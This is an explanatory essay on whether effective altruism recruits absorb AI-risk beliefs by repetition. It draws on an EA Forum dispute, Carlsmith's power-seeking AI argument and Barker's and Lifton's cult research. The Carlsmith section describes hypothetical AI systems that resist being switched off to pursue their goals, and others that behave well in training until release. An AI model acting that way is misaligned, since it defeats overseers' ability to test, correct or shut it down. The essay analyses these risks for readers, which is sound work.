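# Do newcomers to effective altruism absorb AI-risk beliefs by repetition, and is that cult-like?

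## How people enter effective altruism and AI safety, and the terms of the dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to help others most with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. It took shape about fifteen years ago among philosophers at Oxford, and the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer helped to launch it. It first focused on finding which charitable programmes in poor countries save the most lives for a given donation. Singer (2026) says in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the movement's donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities that evaluators expect to save more than 340,000 lives.

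Outsiders now know EA better for the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could become powerful enough to cause human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. EA writers call such dangers existential risks. Critics inside and outside the movement say that newcomers learn to repeat claims about AI catastrophe before they can defend them, and that close social circles then protect those claims from challenge. Some of these critics call this cult-like indoctrination, and in 2026 the charge reached American national politics.

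### How AI became the most prominent cause

An argument about the number of future people led effective altruists from malaria to AI. If people who do not yet exist count morally, and a trillion of them might one day live, then cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of one percentage point saves ten million lives in expectation. Few bednet programmes can match that. People who give this much weight to the distant future are called longtermists. The Economist's leader *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted in 2026, praises the movement's record in predicting fast AI progress but objects to this reasoning. It argues that nobody can estimate such quantities well, and that in a crude sum even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the claims of people alive now.

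The shift shows up in the EA Survey, a recurring poll of people in the movement. Julie Pedersen and David Moss analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. About 35% of respondents rated AI risks a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, though the two causes' average ratings were tied. In 2015 global health had led clearly. Some members now expect AI to become dangerous within ten years and see no need to appeal to the interests of future generations. But respondents who rated AI higher also wanted a far larger share of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, so the older argument about future generations still has influence.

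Effective altruists fund causes other than AI safety, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement without directing it. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has for years received much more money. Abi Olvera, a member of the movement, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

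The rationalist community and the field of AI safety overlap with EA, and critics often treat all three as one group. The rationalist community grew up online around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its errors. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was warning about AI before EA had a name. AI safety consists of technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and policy work on limiting the damage if they do not. A rationalist may give nothing to charity, a donor to malaria programmes may never have opened LessWrong, and an engineer may test AI models for a living without holding any view on how to do the most good. But many people belong to two or all three of the groups, and the groups share conferences, forums and funders.

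### The usual route in

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (2026) has the best current figures on the movement's size. In 2025, about 58,000 people took at least one step to explore EA through a CEA programme. About 10,000 of them engaged more than once, and about 4,900 had begun to take substantial action. By a separate measure, about 2,700 recent participants held jobs that CEA regards as clearly high-impact. The first three figures grew by 20–25% in a year, after two years of moderate decline. They cover only CEA's programmes, and CEA warns that its categories will often misclassify individuals, since a deeply committed person may never attend a conference.

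Newcomers commonly start with a friend's recommendation, a podcast or book, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, or a student group's introductory event. Online, they choose their own reading from what EA organisations have published, while in student groups the organisers choose it, often with support from a mentor at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Nobody has much control over newcomers at this stage. They can leave having spent only an evening, and most do roughly that.

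If she stays, the next step is an introductory fellowship, typically an eight-week course of set readings discussed with a facilitator. CEA chooses the readings for its online courses, and local organisers choose their own, often by adapting a syllabus already used in the movement. Around 1,700 people finished such a course in 2025, counting graduates of CEA's online courses and of the student groups it supports, and assuming no overlap. The facilitator is important because he is usually the first person to hear her objections. Organisers also start to influence what she does next. CEA encourages the groups it mentors to send committed members to conferences, for instance by holding sessions where members fill in their applications together.

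Newcomers drawn to AI then take a specialist course, and many people start with one without having gone through EA. The largest provider is BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to BlueDot's *About us* page, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and it had trained more than 10,000 people by late 2026. The courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours. Most people begin with AGI Strategy, named for artificial general intelligence, which means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. BlueDot's staff choose the curriculum, and BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. This route also has ties to EA, whose opportunities board lists BlueDot's *AI Governance Course* and tags it, among other things, as a way to become more engaged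 with EA.

The newcomer next goes to a conference or a retreat. EA Global, the main conference series, drew 2,943 people in 2025, and the regional EAGx events drew 3,238. By this stage there is little set reading, and she learns mostly from conversation. CEA decides who gets into EA Global, and its admission standard roughly matches its description of someone who has started to act on EA principles. It also pays much of the cost. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) puts the net cost of that event, the largest up to then with 1,596 attendees, at around $850 per person.

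The last step is a funded job at a research organisation, an AI company, a government institute or a group that recruits more newcomers. Employers and grantmakers decide who gets these jobs, and much of the money behind them comes originally from a few rich donors. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026), a hostile account, names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but this figure does not show how many would have found such work anyway.

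Influence over a newcomer grows as she becomes more involved. At the start, other people choose some of her reading, and her reaction has no consequences. By the specialist course, one organisation may choose the texts, run the discussion and fund her career change. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* (2026), an attack in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, draws the harshest conclusion from this, that job opportunities "shift the publicly stated, if not privately believed, attitudes" of students. The mechanism is plausible, because a person who hopes for a grant has a reason to keep her doubts quiet. But medical schools and trade unions also teach people and then help them find work, and few people consider that indoctrination.

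Agreement among highly engaged people may also reflect a selection effect, since those who found the case weak may have left earlier. Pedersen and Moss found that highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher than less engaged ones did. The highly engaged also gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the rest. These differences could arise because engagement persuades people, because people who already worry about AI engage more, or because the unpersuaded leave, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

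### Cached phrases, inside views and deference

The word critics use most often, "cached", comes from the rationalists themselves. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Cached Thoughts*, borrowed it from computing, where a cache stores the result of an earlier calculation for reuse. He argued that because neurons are slow, most human thinking probably consists of looking up stored answers. In his example, a man hears his know-it-all neighbour say that the way to remove a chimney is to knock out the fireplace, let the bricks drop, knock those out, and repeat until the chimney is gone. Years later, the man wants his own chimney removed, remembers the remark and follows it, with bad results. Yudkowsky suspected that the man would have examined the idea more carefully if he had thought of it himself.

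A cached phrase is a sentence that someone repeats from memory without having worked through the reasons for it. LessWrong's *Cached Thought* entry is slightly broader and also includes conclusions that a person once reached for herself and never revisited. The dispute about EA is mainly about ideas copied from other people.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a stock reply that dismisses existential risk. When he raised the subject, he wrote, decent people would answer that maybe the human species does not deserve to survive, which they would never have said of their own children. People can repeat stock phrases to dismiss AI risk as easily as to affirm it. He also warned that readers would think of any opinion they found silly as a "cached thought", and he acknowledged that the standard answer may turn out to be the best one.

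The chimney example also illustrates the terms "inside view" and "deference". A builder has an inside view if she believes the neighbour's method is dangerous because she understands how the stack carries its weight and can say which brick will bring the rest down. A homeowner who knows nothing about masonry practises deference if he asks the builder and adopts her belief because he thinks she knows better. Neither he nor the man in the story could explain the physics, but the homeowner's position is much stronger because he made a judgement about whom to trust and can say whose word he is relying on.

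In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats trust in others as unavoidable and asks when agreement counts as evidence. If disciples repeat whatever Guru Jane says, their agreement adds nothing to her word, just as a second copy of a newspaper adds nothing to the first. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing also rely on specialists rather than analysing the data themselves, but their agreement does count because they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. The test for a newcomer who defers on AI is therefore how she chose her experts, and whether those experts reached their views separately or copied one another (an information cascade).

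### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen mainly distinguishes two kinds of group, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear relevant outside voices because the group has left them out, often by accident. He imagines getting his news from friends who are all professors of aesthetics. Even if every friend was intelligent and reliable, he would hear all about new opera but might miss his country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders but have learned to regard them as dishonest, malicious or incompetent. Nguyen's main example is the audience of Rush Limbaugh, the American conservative radio host, whose constant attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners a reason to discount any correction in advance. Nguyen's strict definition of an echo chamber also requires members to share a core set of beliefs that includes the grounds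 for distrusting everyone else.

One good conversation with an informed outsider may burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber, because members expected the outsider to say such things. Nguyen sees a close parallel between echo chambers and accounts of cult indoctrination in which a group isolates recruits from everyone else. He notes that many mental health professionals accept those accounts, while some scholars of religion reject them as a way to discredit minority faiths.

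One result in the EA Survey bears weakly on which description fits EA. Respondents were on average mildly sceptical that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and those who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea. An echo chamber would produce that pattern, but so would a group that had studied a neglected subject and concluded that the mainstream was behind. How members treat competent critics would distinguish the two, but a survey of attitudes does not measure that.

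### Three questions, and a fourth

The accusation combines claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people repeat beliefs they have not examined. One can check this fairly directly by asking a person to give her reasons for a belief, answer a serious objection and say what would change her mind.

A newcomer might repeat claims about AI risk because she was taught hurriedly, reasonably trusts a well-informed friend, or fears losing a grant. These causes look alike from outside. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at EA Global in New York, said that he had found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" and later decided he had been "totally wrong". He could have said this whether he had worked through the arguments, trusted people who had, or simply got used to the people around him.

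The dispute is also about whether to call the process indoctrination. Indoctrination requires some interference with a person's ability or freedom to weigh reasons, such as cutting off her other contacts or making it hard to leave. Repetition alone is not enough, since every school uses a lot of it. Scholars who study high-control groups have more exact criteria.

Whether AI really threatens humanity is a fourth question, and answers to the other three do not settle it. A child who reads on a cereal packet that the Earth is four and a half billion years old, and repeats it, is right. Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, calculated from the planet's rate of heat loss that it was tens of millions of years old. He reasoned carefully but wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior by conduction alone. Similarly, a student who cannot defend any claim about AI catastrophe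 may be repeating something true, and a patient, well-read sceptic may be wrong. Nor does evidence for a claim show that the people repeating it understand it. The Economist observes that many recent AI safety incidents resemble scenarios that EA blogs set out years ago. That counts in favour of the people who worked the scenarios out, but it does not show whether a newcomer who repeats them has understood why they were plausible.

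## A 2022 forum dispute about talking points on AI risk

In mid-2022 a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, published a short post called *Think about EA alignment like skill mastery, not cult indoctrination*. It began with a joke the author had heard from people who recruit for EA, who would say they wanted to indoctrinate newcomers, sort of like cults do, and then add that this was fine because EA isn't a cult. The author thought the joke encouraged a harmful way of thinking about recruitment. In the comments, other members asked whether recruiters really behaved like that.

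Members often criticised their own culture that year. The Forum's index of posts on *Effective altruism culture* includes "Deference Culture in EA", from June 2022, and *Link post for 2022 July EA Updates* (2022) lists a post titled "How To Prevent EA From Ever Turning Into a Cult". Members were therefore discussing the comparison with cults four years before it came up in national politics.

### What the author claimed

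The author described cult indoctrination as gaslighting people into believing that only one thing can be true, by repeating talking points and creating closed social circles. According to the post's summary, people who try to bring others into EA often use techniques associated with such indoctrination.

The author wanted recruiters to treat EA as a skill instead. Someone who masters a skill practises it deliberately and often, finds herself thinking about it in the shower, and comes to understand how its parts fit together, which rationalists call "gears-level" understanding. This is close to what the previous section called an inside view. The author thought that introductory fellowships, book recommendations and club meetings already gave newcomers some practice. They suggested adding readings with questions that newcomers would want to think about in their spare time, and teaching the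 reasons behind estimates of existential risk more than the estimates.

There was also advice for talking to sceptics. If a student doubts that anyone could ever build a superintelligent AGI, one far more capable than people, it is useless to tell her that AI safety is pressing because such a system may pose an existential risk. The recruiter should first find out how she thinks AI works and build from there.

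The author accepted that this kind of teaching may produce people who disagree with the movement. They preferred people with sound models of their own, even models far from the standard EA view, to believers who had not mastered the ideas. The phrase "EA alignment" in the title fits this preference poorly. Another critique on the Forum, *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, warns against confusing the general goal of doing the most good with accepting a full package of orthodox views. A student who shares the goal but rejects the case for AI risk after studying it would be a success by the author's standard, though a recruiter who counts converts to AI safety would record her as a failure.

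### The replies

One commenter asked the author to support the claim about cult techniques, saying that it appeared in the summary but the post never argued for it. The commenter had seen a lot of community building (recruiting and supporting members) and said they more often saw the opposite. In their experience, organisers were such nerds that they couldn't help getting into friendly debates, and they spent many hours on dinners and courses meant to be open to newcomers.

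The author replied with two examples of what they meant by repeating talking points. One was using cached phrases without explaining where they came from. The other was a kind of conversation, which the author admitted was a bit of a caricature. An effective altruist says that animals may matter morally, and the other person says she doesn't think they do. The effective altruist answers that if they do matter, quadrillions of lives are at stake.

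That last answer relies on multiplying a small chance by a huge number, the same kind of calculation that led effective altruists to focus on extinction risk. But the speaker has not said how large the chance is or given the listener any reason to raise her estimate above zero. She rejected a premise, and he responded by describing how important the conclusion would be if the premise were true. Conversations about AI can go wrong in the same way when one person doubts that a catastrophe could happen and the other explains how bad it would be.

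The author's evidence was about 20 personal observations of effective altruists talking to outsiders and of outsiders describing the movement. The author said these could not support any statistical claim about EA as a whole. If one trusts the author's memory, they show that such conversations happen, but not whether they make up a tenth of recruitment conversations or most of them. The author had been thinking back over which conversations went well and which didn't, which is a good way to learn about teaching but a poor way to measure frequency. Readers also couldn't check the cases, because the author declined to name the communities to protect the pseudonym. But the commenters who reported a healthier picture were also relying on personal experience, and at least one of them did community building for a living.

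That full-time community builder could not imagine any sensible group adopting cult indoctrination as a strategy, and asked for examples. The author clarified that the behaviour was unintentional and gave an example about AI. Experienced members, the author wrote, casually tell new ones that some superintelligent AGI is "going to grab all the power" and that nobody will then be able to stop it, without examining the assumptions. The author argued that newer members repeat the phrase without having formed an inside view, and that the whole movement reasons worse as a result.

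The concession about intent weakens the case for the word "indoctrination" more than it weakens the observation, since a student who picks up a slogan from a careless friend understands it no better than one who picks it up from a manipulative one. But most readers take "cult indoctrination" to imply manipulation, and the commenter who had first asked for evidence made this complaint. The commenter agreed that conversations like these happen, but wrote that the examples sounded like very ordinary ineffective communication, which made the phrase misleading. Sociologists have studied what separates indoctrination from ordinary persuasion in religious movements, but the thread did not get far with that question.

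One commenter objected to the contrast between skills and cults. While learning martial arts, mathematics and music, the commenter had met charismatic teachers, authority that students were not encouraged to question, and classmates who seemed to accept everything, but would not call any of those classes a cult. By comparison, EA seemed unusually good at telling even beginners to think for themselves, and unusually willing to discuss whether it was a cult. The objection shows that the post's proposed solution, treating EA as a skill, is incomplete, since a karate student can practise a movement for years on her instructor's word alone. The same commenter worried that readers would reduce the post to "just conceptualize EA as a skill", a phrase that people could also repeat without thinking.

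To illustrate closed social circles, the author linked to one recent account by someone who embraced EA and still had trouble fitting into a group. Another commenter replied that senior people in the movement actively recommend keeping friends outside it, partly because spending time only with people who agree is bad for one's thinking. This commenter thought that when circles do shrink, it is because people enjoy the company of those who share their values. That is a more innocent cause than a leader's order, but it can still produce an epistemic bubble. The advice also matters little if members don't follow it, and nobody in the thread gave figures on whether they do.

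### One sentence taken apart

The author complained that people who talk about a power-grabbing AGI skip the assumptions behind the argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and put a probability on each. The paper is about AI systems that he called APS systems. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

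| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
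| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability applies only if everything in the rows above it has already happened. The 40% in the fifth row is therefore the chance that humanity permanently loses control if badly behaved AI has already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, not the overall chance that AI takes over.

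The phrase repeated on the Forum corresponds to the fifth row, stated as a certainty. It assumes the AGI exists and leaves out why anyone would build or release it. It also leaves out why a machine would want power, which is probably the first thing a sceptical listener would ask. Carlsmith answers that power is useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI system set to raise a company's sales has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't sell anything once it is off. He compares this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the people cleaning it, whereas an AI agent with a plan might.

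He also took the doubts seriously. Perhaps collections of narrow, specialised systems will do most of the valuable work, leaving little need for AI agents that plan. Ordinary testing might expose most dangerous behaviour before release, and companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to look for it. Even an AI system that did seek power would have to get past the computer security of its time, and it might need chips from factories that cost billions of dollars to build. Smaller disasters could lead governments to recall products or ban some systems. But AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from early accidents, and careful developers might lose out to reckless ones. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that people would keep or regain control, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

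Someone who knows only the phrase misses how much the total depends on the individual estimates. Carlsmith put both the difficulty of building safe systems (row 3) and the failure to regain control (row 5) at 40%. A student who raises both to 80% and keeps the other four figures gets a total of about 21%, while one who lowers both to 20% gets about 1.3%. Their totals differ by a factor of sixteen, yet either student might agree when a friend says that an AGI is going to grab all the power.

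Two people can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. Suppose one student sees an 80% chance that safe systems will be very hard to build, but only a 20% chance that people will fail to regain control after an accident. Her roommate swaps the two numbers, thinking that safe systems are probably manageable but that any serious failure will be nearly impossible to reverse. Both arrive at 5.1%, as Carlsmith did. The student has more reason to fund research on how to train AI systems, and the roommate has more reason to worry about whether anyone could shut them down. With an inside view, each could explain this to the other.

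Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10%, but he did not say which premises' probabilities had changed. He had never put much trust in the exact number. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. The passage of time most directly affects the first row, the probability that APS systems will exist by 2070. A reader who now considers this certain and changes nothing else gets about 8%.

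### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of premises tends to give a low result, which some people consider a flaw in the method. Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple stage fallacy". Most people hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. If someone cautiously gives each step of a ten-step argument 90%, the total comes to 35%. If they split every step in two and give each half 90%, the total falls to 12% without any new evidence.

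People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. To judge whether humanity could regain control, a student has to picture a world that has failed to act on a series of warnings and then suffered a trillion-dollar disaster. If she pictures today's governments at their most competent, she will underestimate the risk. The conclusion can also be true even when a premise is false. Someone without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity, or someone might release one by accident. For this reason, Carlsmith treated his 5% as a lower bound on the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

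He did not think people should stop multiplying probabilities, because some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and that is easy to miss in a shorter argument. To check his estimate, he tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this proved little, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. The objection is a good reason to suspect that the total is too low, but it doesn't support the forum phrase, which doesn't include a probability.

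Carlsmith also had a worry that pointed the other way, similar to the Forum author's worry about closed circles. He talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already concerned about it. He was already concerned too, or he would not have taken the job. He expected this to distort his judgement in ways he could only partly correct. Even a detailed inside view can therefore be skewed by the people someone discusses it with.

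Memorising the six premises would not be enough either, because other writers divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims against Carlsmith's premises and notes that the two sets are closely related but not identical. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training or already in use. A student who understood Carlsmith's argument, rather than only memorising his list, would see that this claim threatens his hope that testing will catch most problems, since a system that can tell when it is in training could behave well until its release.

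## The Unification Church: what a study of recruitment measured

The people who argued about "cult indoctrination" on the EA Forum never agreed on what would count as an example. Much of the research on that question goes back to Chinese Communist re-education in the 1950s and to the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies.

Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954. Its scripture teaches that Jesus died before he could marry and start a sinless family, and that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930. Moon was born in 1920. His young Western followers spent long hours raising money and seeking recruits in the street, and they married partners he had chosen for them. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, doubts that they ever numbered more than a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s, but almost everyone had heard of Moon. When pollsters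 showed about a thousand Americans a list of 155 names, more of them said they did not admire Moon than said so of anyone else except Charles Manson. Many parents decided that only brainwashing could explain why their children had joined. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the faith.

### How Barker counted the people who said no

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, set out to test the parents' explanation and published the results in 1984 as *The Making of a Moonie: Brainwashing or Choice?* The idea came from a church member who, Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, complained to her that another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on press reports and one disaffected former member. When she replied that the church had left scholars little alternative,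 he asked whether she would do a study if she had access.

It took her about two years to get the terms she wanted, which were independent funding and a list of every British member from which to choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* gives her questionnaire samples as 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

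Most usefully, she followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Studying only members and former members, who can explain why they joined or left, would have missed the people who came for a weekend and went home.

The workshops were supposedly where the brainwashing happened. *Book Review & Analysis* (2026), a blog post critical of Barker, summarises the routine she described. The church took guests by bus to a house in the country, where they listened to sermons, held group discussions, sang, prayed and played games. They slept little and exercised before breakfast. Nobody locked the doors, but church members supervised everything. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, adds that members never left guests alone and flattered them constantly. One member told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Barker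 later wrote that the hosts at a camp in California asked guests each morning to recount their dreams and then told them what the dreams really meant.

Some recruiters also hid who they were. A former recruit told The Harvard Crimson in 1977 that his hosts had called themselves the Creative Community Project. On about the fifth day, he looked at a book he wasn't supposed to see and found out that they belonged to the Unification Church. In Barker's data, 18% of American members admitted that they had not known it was Moon's church until after they joined.

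### What the numbers can and cannot show

Of every hundred people who went to a two-day workshop, about ten joined for more than a week and four were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". On a scale from rational choice to irresistible brainwashing, she placed recruits considerably nearer to rational choice, though she did not claim that they chose free of influence.

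*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study from around the same time, produced a similar result. It tested people during a 21-day series of workshops. 71% dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined believed the church's teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. This suggests that friends outside the group may protect a newcomer more than scepticism does. However, Barker gives the size of the study as 104 people, so the comparison includes only about nine joiners.

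Barker's numbers rule out a technique that works on nearly everyone, but the pressure may still have had an effect. If, say, one guest in a hundred would have joined after hearing the same lectures without the flattery and constant company, then the pressure multiplied recruitment by ten. Testing this would have required running both kinds of workshop with similar guests, and Barker observed only the kind the church offered. Four in a hundred is also a high yield for a weekend, given that full-time members gave up their careers.

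Another objection in the blog post is that the workshops may only have prepared people for stronger conditioning after they joined. Barker's own account gives this some support. Members saw outsiders as satanic and might feel bound to report one another's doubts to the leaders, so they found it very hard to discuss those doubts with anyone. But most people who joined left within two years, without a deprogrammer.

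The few recruits who stayed accumulated over time, and *Living the Divine Principle* (Barker, 1978) found that roughly half of the British members had belonged for three years or more. A visitor to a church centre would not have seen this turnover, and so would have overestimated the share of recruits who stayed. Surveys of effective altruists have the same weakness when they reach mainly people who are still involved.

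### Lifton's eight criteria

The best-known description of indoctrination predates the panic about the Moonies. In 1954 and 1955 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed forty people in Hong Kong, Westerners and Chinese, who had been through the Communist programme called thought reform. Many of the Westerners had been in prison. The programme combined confession of past evil with re-education, often under great emotional pressure. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Lifton used these interviews to draw up eight criteria for judging any environment.

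| Criterion | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | Leaders control what members see, hear, read and say, and try to reach their private thoughts as well |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events so that they seem spontaneous, and justify this by a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Members divide the world into pure and impure, and feel constant guilt for falling short |
| Cult of confession | Members must reveal everything about themselves, and even confess to things they did not do |
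| Sacred science | The doctrine counts as both holy and scientifically certain, so a critic is wicked as well as wrong |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases replace the analysis of hard questions |
| Doctrine over person | A member whose experience contradicts the doctrine must reinterpret the experience |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist and who does not |

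Of Lifton's criteria, "loading the language" is the closest to the complaint about newcomers to EA. His term for the stock phrases is "thought-terminating clichés". Each reduces a complicated human problem to a few words that are easy to memorise and sound final, and people begin and end their analysis with it. His main example was "bourgeois mentality". A Chinese student who wanted to express himself, explore another idea or find some balance in a political judgement might be told that this was bourgeois mentality, which ended the discussion. Other phrases, such as "liberation" and "progressive", stood for ultimate good.

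Lifton thought this kind of language narrows a person's ability to think and feel. One of his subjects, Mr. Hu, said that after using the same pattern of words for so long, "you feel chained". The phrases may give a sense of insight at first, but unease tends to follow. Some people then repeat the jargon more loudly to hide their doubts, while others use it in public and look for better words in private. A listener cannot easily tell either group from sincere believers.

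A cached phrase becomes a thought-terminating cliché only when people use it to shut down questions. Suppose a newcomer says an AGI will grab all the power, and a friend asks why a machine would want power. If the newcomer says she doesn't know and goes to find out, she was repeating a cached phrase. If she replies that people who ask such things aren't "value-aligned", she is using that term much as the Communists used "bourgeois mentality". Critics can do the same by answering an argument about AI with the word "cult".

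People who borrow Lifton's list often leave out his caveat that every organisation has loaded language to some degree. He wrote that all systems of belief depend on it, partly because talking alike shows that people belong together. Thought reform went much further because its jargon expressed certainties that nobody was allowed to question. Jargon at an EA meeting is therefore weak evidence of thought reform until we see how people respond when someone questions it.

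Lifton also disliked the word "brainwashing", which an American journalist had coined from a Chinese expression. By 1961 segregationists were accusing supporters of racial equality of having been brainwashed by the left. Lifton did use the word "cult", and in a 1989 preface he listed three features of cults: a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes an object of worship, patterns of thought reform, and exploitation of recruits from above. By then deprogrammers were using his chapter on the eight criteria. He had also heard that cult leaders were studying it, apparently to show that their groups were different.

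### The dispute over coercive persuasion

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking cyanide. Journalists then began to lump very different religious groups together as "cults". *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) cites a Washington survey from two months after the deaths that included a cult the researchers had invented. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

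Psychologists and psychiatrists tended to explain membership by coercive persuasion, meaning psychological pressure strong enough to override a person's judgement. Sociologists tended to reject this explanation, though there were exceptions on both sides. The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer supported the first view in *The process of brainwashing* with cases such as that of a couple in a West Virginia group. They had once been good citizens and loving parents. After their 23-month-old son allegedly hit or pushed the leader's grandchild, the leader demanded an apology, and the father beat the boy for more than two and a half hours, and the boy died. The case strongly suggests that the group influenced the parents, but it was chosen because it ended in a death, so it cannot show what usually happens to members.

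The sociologist Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, describes how believers in brainwashing trace the supposed technique from the Soviet purge trials through Communist China to the new religions. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that recruits to the new religions, unlike prisoners in China, could go home.

The two sides also relied on accounts from different people. According to Barker, supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members and drew mainly on people who had left, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Several studies found that deprogrammed former members condemned their groups more harshly than those who had left on their own. Current members, though, have reasons to hide their doubts from researchers. Some sociologists also accepted the church's invitations to conferences, a practice Barker defended. Her counts of who joined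 and who left are the strongest evidence in the dispute because they depend least on people's accounts of their own motives.

The American Psychological Association (APA) faced the question in 1987. A few years earlier, it had agreed to set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion, which Singer chaired. According to *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986), most members of the responsible APA board thought the draft report they saw in late 1986 was good. According to an internal history by Fowler and Bigg (1989), the APA signed a brief on coercive persuasion in a California court case against the Unification Church in February 1987, then withdrew in March, saying it should have waited for the task force. It told the court that withdrawing did not mean it endorsed the opposite view.

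On 11 May the board of the American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour and even-handedness. One outside reviewer wrote that "brainwashing" was a sensationalist term that explained nothing. The other complained that the task force had no good data and that the dependency it described also occurs in psychotherapy and in some families. But the board added in its memo that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. People have since cited this memo as proof that psychologists had rejected the whole theory. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes that reading, and the memo's wording supports a narrower one, that the board rejected only this report.

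The idea of an irresistible technique has lost support since then. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, calls the term "brainwashing" widely discredited and notes that most groups have high turnover. It attributes long membership to more ordinary causes, such as having a spouse and children inside the group and broken ties with old friends outside it.

### A five-part test

Both sides could use a test of how a group treats its members, which is easier to observe than whether anyone has lost their free will. Five questions cover most of what Lifton and Barker described.

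- Do leaders control whom members see? At the workshops, church members stayed with guests all the time, and full members lived in a closed community.
- Do leaders control what members know? Some Moonies hid the name of the church from the people they were recruiting.
- Do members suffer for expressing doubt? Unificationists risked having their doubts reported to the leaders.
- Does leaving cost a great deal? A guest could go home after the weekend, but a full member might have given up a career and married someone inside the church.
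- Is there a leader whom nobody may question? "I am your brain," Moon told his followers, according to Sexton.

The Unification Church meets most of these conditions, yet it lost most of its recruits. A high drop-out rate therefore doesn't show that a group isn't cult-like, and that applies to EA's student groups too. The test leaves out jargon, long hours, intense friendships and a sense of mission because too many harmless groups have them.

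Even the shorter list fits respectable institutions. An army cuts recruits off from their families during basic training and can jail them for leaving. Monks may give up their property, live apart from the world and obey an abbot. Employees of a start-up may see nobody but their colleagues for months and lose valuable shares if they quit. Control of contacts and penalties for leaving are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a group is a cult. They count for more if leaders impose them on purpose to keep people in, or hide them until it is too late.

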